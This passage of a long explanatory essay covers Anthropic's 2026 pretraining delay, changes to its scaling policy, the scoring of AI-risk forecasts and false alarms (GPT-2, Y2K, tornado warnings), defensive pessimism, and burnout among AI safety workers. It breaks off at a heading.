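In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest stage of building a model.

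No incident had prompted Anthropic to delay pretraining its next frontier model. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

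Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimated delay is short because research continues during the pause, so when pretraining starts, the company can use better methods than it would have had in November.

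The 14-day wait should have more effect if the company keeps it up, because it delays every new model and each model helps to build the next. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the same wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the two results are not independent, and both depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI would improve itself.

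The purpose was to move staff to alignment work as well as to postpone dangerous abilities. In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work, and in a year they do 100. AI safety organisations had about 600 full-time technical researchers in September 2025, so the transfer could matter more than the delay, depending on how long the staff stay and how useful they turn out to be.

The forecasters called Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even the best safety practices Anthropic hopes to spread are woefully inadequate. We can't learn much from either reaction about Karnofsky's fear of looking deluded, because these critics were already worried. The announcement was also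 much milder than the pause Karnofsky had in mind, because Anthropic did not claim to have found a danger that others couldn't see.

### Was the rule at fault, or the company's will?

Karnofsky mostly blames the design of the old policy. Another reading is that the company was right to assume danger until it could show otherwise, but lacked the resolve to keep doing so when the assumption became burdensome.

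The timing of several changes favours the rival reading. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, two weeks after saying that it had become hard to rule out that a model had reached it. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) set the equivalent threshold at a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation. The company could defend each change on its merits, but a company looking for ways out would have made similar changes at about the same times.

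Anthropic also did not make some promises that it could have kept without falling behind. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. Karnofsky himself believes that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, Anthropic was never willing to pause, and the old policy's most demanding requirements were never fairly tested.

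But the policy's design was faulty, even if Anthropic also lacked the will to pause. If Anthropic had paused because it could not rule out danger, it could have resumed only after ruling it out, and nine months of work had not been enough to do that for one model and one kind of weapon. The policy did not specify what a company should do if it paused in good faith and the evidence then stayed ambiguous for years while its rivals continued.

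Amodei's current position reverses the burden of proof. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Doubt was supposed to be enough to stop the company under the old policy, but now it must be convinced that it cannot build AI safely, which may never happen when the evidence is ambiguous.

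The 14-day wait avoids some of the trouble with both. It applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to decide first whether a particular model is dangerous, and an assessor can't help the company avoid the delay by understating the risk. It also ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests show. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would also bind Anthropic's American rivals and make the promise harder to rewrite.

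## Have warnings about AI been too pessimistic, and what do false alarms cost?

Holden Karnofsky opposed pausing on weak evidence partly because he thought people would treat the pause as a false alarm, a warning of harm that doesn't occur. Critics say that people who worry about AI have already raised too many false alarms. That complaint is easier to judge if we separate forecasts of what AI will be able to do from forecasts of harm. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. This counts in favour of those who expected fast progress, but it doesn't show whether they are right about catastrophe.

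### How forecasts are scored

In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. A common way to mark such a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

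(p − o)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Events with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen, so one bad score proves little, and forecasters are usually compared on their average score over many questions.

Exaggerating a risk to be safe makes a forecaster's average score worse. Suppose she believes that an event has a 10 percent chance. If she reports 10 percent, her expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If she reports 30 percent, it is 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09, or 0.13. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 by which she exaggerated.

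Nobody can usefully score a P(doom) this way. If AI causes human extinction, no one will be left to work out the scores. Any survivors will find that the lowest forecast did best, whatever the true risk was. The differences would also be tiny. If humanity survives to 2100, a 3 percent forecast of extinction will score 0.0009, and a 0.38 percent forecast will score 0.00001.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on forecasts of these risks comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

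### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to work around these problems with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments. For forecasts about dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast.

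Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction includes cases where fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01 percent | 0.35 percent |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13 percent | 12 percent |
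| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001 percent | 0.02 percent |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent | 3 percent |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and the gap hardly narrowed after four months of argument. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

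People who were good at reciprocal scoring, which means predicting other forecasters' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.088 percent, and the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 percent. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other's answers, and they may have already known what their friends thought, because they are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

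The experts were not a typical sample either. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, but 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about half of the experts had dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. They also noticed that in a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the question's format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less.

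Despite their low estimates of AI risk, the superforecasters gave it the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one. After the tournament, the institute asked them to imagine a world that spent nothing on these dangers and divide $50 billion among them, and they put nuclear war first. Hadshar suggests that they saw work on AI risk as underfunded at the margin.

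### Who underestimated AI?

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), questions about long passages of text (QuALITY) and the Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

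| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| MMLU | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| QuALITY | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters were further off. This should make people trust the superforecasters less about AI's future abilities. How much it should change people's views on extinction risk depends on why the two groups disagreed.

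After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent. The experts, fewer than 25 of them, raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Assuming AGI therefore only reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about nine to six. Most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it, which scores on mathematics tests can't resolve.

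Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too hopeful about clean technology, the experts more so. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend.

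The Forecasting Research Institute also found no consistent relationship between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. This is weak evidence either way, because most of the 38 questions had little to do with how AI might cause a catastrophe.

People who worry about AI have sometimes overestimated how fast it would improve. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the group's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 people who made forecasts for 2025. Each did worst at predicting AI's results on a test of programming or AI research, where they expected faster progress than occurred. Another forecaster wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

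### What forecasters expected in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), from August and September, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a $1 million prize for each. One expert cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to work on them.

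On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). If the proof counts as a success for AI, the experts' 10 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81. But some of them had given low figures because the prize rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so the forecast was not purely a judgment about AI's ability.

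Forecasters had already begun to raise their estimates of AI's importance. In spring 2026 the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters started lower and moved further, as they should have after underestimating progress.

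Expectations of faster progress also raise forecasts of harm. In a May and June survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. An expert who becomes convinced that progress is rapid should therefore worry more, even if she learns nothing new about how AI systems behave.

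The same survey asked about smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050. Superforecasters, who in 2022 had been more sceptical than experts about extinction, gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent. The experts also gave a one in four chance that such a disaster, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15 percent by then. People will be able to check that forecast, and the outcome will be better evidence about AI's dangers than another mathematics result.

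### GPT-2, the model that was "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing English. OpenAI released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

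The fear that GPT-2 would be misused had some basis. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a version of it to write about 1,000 public comments on a proposed change to health insurance in Idaho, and people he tested could not tell such comments from human ones. But the widespread abuse that some expected from the full model did not happen. Withholding that model also gave limited protection, because two researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy in August 2019 with about $50,000 worth of computing.

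OpenAI's announcement was a false alarm if it was a forecast of serious harm from this particular model, but it was easier to defend as a reason for a minor precaution. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect its output. A 5 percent chance of serious misuse might have justified the delay, and if warnings correctly put the chance of harm at 5 percent, no harm follows 19 out of 20 of them.

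OpenAI gave no probability when it warned that GPT-2 could be misused, so nobody can measure how accurate the warning was. Journalists instead reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and critics still cite GPT-2 as proof that AI companies raise false alarms. Later models did make machine-written spam and scams common, which suggests that OpenAI had identified a real danger but worried about it one or two models too early.

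### What happens to a warning when there are too many?

A warning is useful to the extent that it separates dangerous cases from safe ones. Suppose that 5 percent of AI models are dangerous and that a group of experts warns about 90 percent of the dangerous ones. If they also warn about 10 percent of the safe ones, the chance that a model is dangerous, given a warning, is

(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1),

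or about 32 percent. If they warn about half of the safe ones, it is only about 9 percent.

| Out of 1,000 models | Warnings about 10 percent of safe models | Warnings about 50 percent of safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms | 95 | 475 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 32 percent | 9 percent |
| Chance of danger without a warning | 0.6 percent | 1 percent |

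If a safeguard is worth using only when the chance of danger is above 20 percent, a company should act on a warning from the careful experts and ignore one from the others. Even if the extra warnings helped the other experts catch 98 percent of the dangerous models, they would do little good, because a model those experts warned about would still have only about a 9 percent chance of being dangerous.

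In this example, even the careful experts are wrong about two warnings out of three. They raise a false alarm about only 10 percent of safe models, but there are 19 times as many safe models as dangerous ones. When a danger is rare, most warnings will be false alarms even if the people giving them are good at their job. Anyone counting false alarms also needs to know how rare the danger was and how many real cases the warnings caught.

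This reasoning assumes that listeners do the arithmetic and keep responding to warnings. In Stephenson's frost-warning example, a user who mainly feared a ruinous month did best by accepting many false alarms, but he acted on every warning, however often earlier ones had been wrong. People may respond less after repeated false alarms. Suppose forecasters warn of 90 percent of storms and 80 percent of residents take shelter when warned. Then 72 percent of the people in danger are protected. If the forecasters issue more warnings and warn of 98 percent of storms, but lose enough trust that only 60 percent of residents take shelter, the share protected falls to 59 percent.

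### Do people stop listening?

Some of the best evidence about false alarms comes from tornadoes, because the American weather service issues thousands of tornado warnings and about three quarters of them are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false alarm rates, allowing for other differences such as the strength of the tornado. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more.

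That pattern in deaths looks like a crying-wolf effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe who took shelter, so they could not show directly that people had ignored the warnings. In a study published in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States. Respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions were unrelated to the actual record in their county. That record also did not predict whether they said they took shelter. People may not do what they say they do in a storm, so the survey doesn't refute the casualty figures, but it does cast doubt on the usual explanation that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings.

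In laboratory experiments published in 2012, the University of Washington psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked volunteers to manage an imaginary road service and decide each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17 percent. A manager who followed that rule perfectly would often salt roads that never froze, and a careless observer would call those nights false alarms even though salting was the right decision.

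In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn gave volunteers advice with different rates of false alarms. People followed the advice less, and made worse decisions, when false alarms were very common. A slight reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Telling people the probability of frost helped more, both in getting them to follow the advice and in improving their decisions. The 2012 experiments had found that people who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more and were less discouraged from acting by larger forecast errors.

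One reason may be that people who are given a probability know in advance that the event might not happen. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of frost is still reasonable after a mild night, unlike a forecast that the roads will freeze. But the volunteers played for small stakes, saw the result of every forecast, and received reliable probabilities. A stated P(doom) has no such record. Giving the number may make a warning more honest, but the experiments don't show that people will trust the number.

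### The year 2000 problem

A successful warning can look like a false alarm because it leads people to prevent the harm. The standard example is the year 2000 problem. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years fixing them, at a cost of roughly $100 billion in the United States alone. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

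The programmers could reply that nothing much happened because they had done their work. The fault was real. In Sheffield, England, the date change caused a hospital computer to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Governments had also become fairly confident by late 1999 that there would be no large disaster, so the quiet new year contradicted the public's fears more than the officials' forecasts.

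Sceptics of the Y2K warnings have better evidence from Italy, Russia and South Korea than from America, because those countries prepared much less and also had few serious problems. Suppose the danger was equally likely to be grave or slight. Suppose also that if it was grave, a well-prepared country had a 95 percent chance of a quiet new year and an unprepared one had a 20 percent chance, and that if it was slight, both were certain to have one. A quiet new year then lowers the probability that the danger was grave from 50 percent to 49 percent if the country was well prepared, and to 17 percent if it was unprepared.

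Those numbers are invented, and defenders of the repairs dispute the comparison, pointing out that the less prepared countries relied less on old computers and could use software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. The economist John Quiggin, who thought the response excessive, argued that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever failed. Waiting would have been sensible for a school timetable but reckless for a nuclear plant. The warning was probably right about some systems and exaggerated for many others.

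AI companies will face the same difficulty. If no one uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon, that could be because the company's filters worked or because the model was never much help. Karnofsky's grey zone, in which nobody can show that the risk is either low or high, would then continue even though no attack had occurred. People would learn more from comparing the model with others that have weaker safeguards than from the absence of attacks.

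### Has the AI safety movement cried wolf?

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

The more likely a forecaster thought disaster was by now, the more the world's survival counts against the warning. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.35 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01 percent. If you now think the two groups are equally likely to be right, reaching 2030 without a catastrophe should lower your confidence in the experts only from 50 to 49.9 percent. If the experts had said 50 percent, it should fall to 33 percent. Roose's observation is strong evidence against predictions of immediate disaster but almost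 none against predictions of a later one.

Defenders of the warnings reply that few people made specific predictions of AI catastrophe that have since proved false. When one of them asked for examples on Twitter, nobody gave one that fit, although fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whom critics often accuse of alarmism, predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

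Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 1999, when he was about 20, that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. That was a different technology, but it is fair to consider that prediction when weighing his later warnings. If a warning has no date, it can't become a false alarm, but nobody can earn credit for it either. Someone who has heard it for 20 years can't tell whether the forecaster is mistaken or the event is still to come.

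Some proposals for caution also looked like predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, suggested strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations, because such models might pose an existential risk if they were badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that size for anyone to download, and it caused no such catastrophe. The Future Society was not predicting that every model above the threshold would be dangerous, but the threshold was so low that critics could easily present the proposal that way.

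Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who himself wants much more work on AI safety, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who proclaimed the imminent arrival of AGI gave AI companies free publicity. He thinks they helped make the companies rich and persuaded governments that the technology was vital to national survival. He adds that their warnings drew attention away from present harms such as fraud and fake pornography, and that people may not listen when AGI does arrive. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the movement's predictions "nearly without exception, wrong".

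The charge that the worriers oversold AI's capabilities has become much harder to defend. Marcus supports his case with a passage from the summer of 2025 in which he dismissed forecasts of AGI within two or three years, partly because language models struggled with reasoning. Little more than a year later, a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though that doesn't make it AGI. Marcus's argument about publicity doesn't depend on whether the warnings were exaggerated, because even an accurate warning that a technology will be enormously powerful can make people want it. It is hard to know how much difference the warnings made, since companies and governments had plenty of other reasons to pursue AI.

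Dario Amodei also blames some of the people who gave warnings for causing a backlash. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had provoked the backlash by calling for extreme action without enough evidence. In his view, politicians were paying more attention to AI's opportunities than to its risks by 2026, although the real danger had come closer.

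Eight months later, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 100 million views, and senators from both American parties responded within about two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that audience with those for two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

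The number of views Coxon's warning received suggests that earlier warnings had not exhausted the public's patience, but people can view a warning without believing it. Lichtenberg points out that people often adopt a claim because they keep encountering it, and that this can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The public had also turned against AI for other reasons. In one recent poll, 64 percent of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity rates.

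Those polls don't show whether people trust warnings about extinction, because someone can oppose a data centre purely over the electricity bill. The public's estimate of the chance of a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 is more relevant. That estimate is 35 percent, only about half of what experts and superforecasters expect, so years of warnings have not made the public more alarmed about that kind of disaster than the forecasters are.

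## What does working from pessimism do to the people who do it?

People who work on AI risk think about catastrophe far more often than the public does. Psychologists have found that expecting the worst helps some anxious people do well at short tasks, but they know much less about what it does to people over a whole career.

### Defensive pessimism

Some people play down their past successes and lower their expectations before a risky situation, to soften the blow of a possible failure. Norem and Cantor (1986) called this defensive pessimism in *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*. For example, a student with excellent marks is convinced that she will fail tomorrow's exam. She imagines oversleeping, misreading a question and running out of time, so she sets two alarms and practises against the clock. Going through the bad outcomes in advance also gives her some control over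 her anxiety.

A hopeless student might imagine the same failures as a defensive pessimist but see no point in preparing. A self-handicapping student might go to a party the night before a test so that she could blame the party for a bad mark. That protects her opinion of her ability but makes failure more likely. Norem (2008), in *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation*, also contrasts defensive pessimism with rumination, which dwells on the past, and with catastrophizing, in which worry about one event spreads to the rest of life.

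Norem and Cantor identified defensive pessimists with a questionnaire. One item asked whether they feared the worst in their studies while knowing things would probably turn out fine. A student who agrees prepares for the worst without quite expecting it, much like engineers who assume a model is dangerous even though they think it is probably safe. The same student may be optimistic about other parts of life, such as parties.

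Norem and Cantor chose 34 strong defensive pessimists and 35 strong optimists, all with good grades, from 1,027 psychology students. The students predicted how well they would do at solving anagrams, and then had two minutes to solve as many as they could. The defensive pessimists predicted worse results for themselves than the optimists did, but the two groups did about equally well.

The researchers then gave everyone false results. Optimists told they had done well felt more in control of their performance than optimists told they had done badly. The defensive pessimists showed no such difference. Norem and Cantor concluded that optimists protect their self-esteem after a failure, by denying that they had control over it, while defensive pessimists protect theirs beforehand.

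### Encouragement made them do worse

Norem and Cantor's *Defensive pessimism* (1986) describes two experiments that suggest low expectations are more than a bad habit for defensive pessimists, and that encouragement can hurt them. The researchers told some defensive pessimists that, given their academic records, they should expect to do well on a test. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, those students raised their expectations and then did much worse than defensive pessimists who received no encouragement. Norem's explanation was that the encouragement made them complacent, so they skipped their usual mental preparation.

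In a later experiment, people prepared to throw darts by imagining what could go wrong and how they would prevent it, imagining throwing perfectly, or imagining a peaceful scene such as a beach. Defensive pessimists threw best after imagining problems and worst after imagining the peaceful scene. Optimists showed the opposite pattern, so imagining problems may help one colleague and hinder another. Norem estimates that 25 to 30 percent of Americans consistently use defensive pessimism in any one part of their lives, such as work.

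The strategy can also lead people to take sensible precautions against a real danger. Norem cites a study of the SARS outbreak in which defensive pessimists worried more about the disease than optimists but also followed more of the health authorities' recommendations.

### Does the rehearsal calm people down?

One theory was that imagining a disaster uses up the anxiety, so the real task comes as a relief. In *The effects of negative reflection for defensive pessimists*, Seery, West and colleagues (2008) compared this with the theory that people stay anxious and use the anxiety. They had 27 defensive pessimists and 31 other students write about an upcoming test going badly, about it going well, or about something relaxing. The students then took the test, a set of word puzzles such as finding the one word that goes with "base", "snow" and "dance" (the answer is "ball").

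Sensors measured how the students' hearts and arteries responded during the test. People's hearts beat faster during a task whether or not they feel able to handle it, but their arteries widen when they feel able and stay narrower when they feel it is too much for them. Psychologists call the response with narrower arteries threat. Defensive pessimists who had imagined failing showed more of this threat response than those who had imagined relaxing, so imagining failure had probably not calmed them.

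Rehearsing failure did make the defensive pessimists more careful. Only 17 percent of those who rehearsed it guessed wrongly even once, compared with 80 percent of those who imagined relaxing. But they did not solve significantly more puzzles. With about nine defensive pessimists in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. If the result holds, it suggests that rehearsing failure suits work in which a wrong answer does harm, such as the final check of a safeguard. It may suit early research less well, because researchers have to try many ideas that turn out to be wrong.

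Seery and colleagues also worried about health. The threat response involves stress hormones that can damage the body over time, so people who provoke it before every difficult task for years might harm their health. The experiment measured the response for only a few minutes.

### The third-year follow-up

In a study published in 1989, Cantor and Norem followed a group of students through college. The defensive pessimists did well in their first year. By the third year, their average grades were slightly below the optimists', and they reported more stress, more psychological symptoms and less satisfaction with life. For a while, psychologists took this as evidence that defensive pessimism wears people out.

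Norem later pointed out that the study had not allowed for how stressed the students were when they arrived. Defensive pessimists use the strategy because they are anxious, so they may have been more stressed all along. A later study added a third group, students who were just as anxious but did not use the strategy. Over the college years, the defensive pessimists' self-esteem rose almost to the optimists' level, while that of the other anxious students fell. The students had chosen their own strategies, so something else may explain the difference, but comparing defensive pessimists with equally anxious students is fairer than comparing them with calm optimists.

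All these students had good records, and in the experiments they faced tasks that lasted minutes and depended on their own efforts. A student who keeps passing exams she expected to fail gets regular evidence that her fears are exaggerated. Someone who works on AI safety may spend ten years on a problem whose outcome depends mostly on companies and governments, and may never find out whether she helped. She also has no earlier successes at aligning very capable AI to reassure her. Norem and Cantor deliberately left out students whose past results gave them good reason to expect failure. A researcher who sincerely puts her P(doom) at 90 percent resembles those students more than the ones in the experiments. The research is a reason not to tell an anxious colleague to relax just before an important test, but it gives little support for a group staying pessimistic for years.

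### Anxiety can lower a forecast

People who frighten themselves to prepare may also change their estimate of the risk, without any new evidence. Shepperd, Grace and colleagues (2005) tested whether anxiety has this effect in *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*. Students drank a cup of coffee, took a verbal reasoning test and predicted their scores. Some expected their results within minutes, others in three days. All of the coffee was decaffeinated, but after the test the researchers told half of the students that it had been strong and might make them jittery.

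In one experiment, researchers analysed the score predictions of 101 students who had taken a test and drunk decaffeinated coffee. Among students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated, those who expected their results in three days predicted higher scores than they had earned, while those who expected them within minutes did not. But students who believed they had drunk strong coffee stayed optimistic even when they expected their results within minutes. They could blame the coffee for their nerves, so they had less reason to take the nerves as a sign that they had done badly. The experiment suggests that anxiety can cause gloomier predictions as well as result from them.

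In this experiment anxiety made the predictions more accurate, because the calmer students were too hopeful. In an earlier study that Shepperd and colleagues describe, students were too optimistic three weeks before an exam, about right just after it, and too pessimistic moments before they got their marks. Anxiety lowers an estimate whether or not it was already too low. These students were predicting their own scores, and anxiety may have less effect on practised forecasters of world events.

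### Burnout among AI safety workers

Some recent survey figures come from Spencer Greenberg, who described them on the 80,000 Hours podcast. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives these shares of respondents who reported each problem:

| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68 percent |
| Imposter syndrome (feeling like a fraud) | 60 percent |
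| Burnout | 59 percent |
| Guilt | 56 percent |
| Anxiety or worry | 54 percent |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32 percent |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29 percent |
| Fear of death | 22 percent |

Fifty-two percent of respondents said that such problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45 percent had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder. People who are struggling may be more willing to answer a survey on this subject, so the true rates could be lower.

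Hopelessness and fear of death, the complaints a bleak outlook would most obviously cause, are near the bottom of the list. The most common complaints also trouble people in other demanding jobs. One commenter on the post compared them with figures for young academics, 51 percent of whom had considered leaving because of their mental health at work. The commenter suspected that AI safety workers found it flattering to blame their distress on the importance of their cause, when long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of it.

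Another reader replied that AI safety has more money and fewer of academia's troubles, so similar levels of distress would suggest that the subject itself is the cause. But much of the field's work is insecure. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine late-stage fellowships in AI safety or governance, 21.5 percent had done another at some point. MATS, a leading programme, recently accepted 4 to 7 percent of applicants. To separate the effect of the subject from that of job insecurity, researchers would have to compare people with equally secure jobs who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

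*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely*, a 2024 survey of people pursuing AI safety careers in Australia and New Zealand, found that 83 percent at least sometimes had negative emotions such as self-doubt. Most people in most professions would probably say the same. Respondents rated a lack of well-paid local jobs as their biggest obstacle.

Apart from such surveys, the evidence is mainly testimony. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field describes patterns that go well beyond a fear of doom. A therapist can notice things that a questionnaire misses, but sees only people who have asked for help. Public information about why people leave also comes mostly from their own accounts. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) reported that one researcher was leaving Anthropic partly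 to write poetry, and that another had left OpenAI over ethical concerns. A few public resignations can't show how many people leave quietly because they are exhausted or have found a better job.

### "Death with Dignity"

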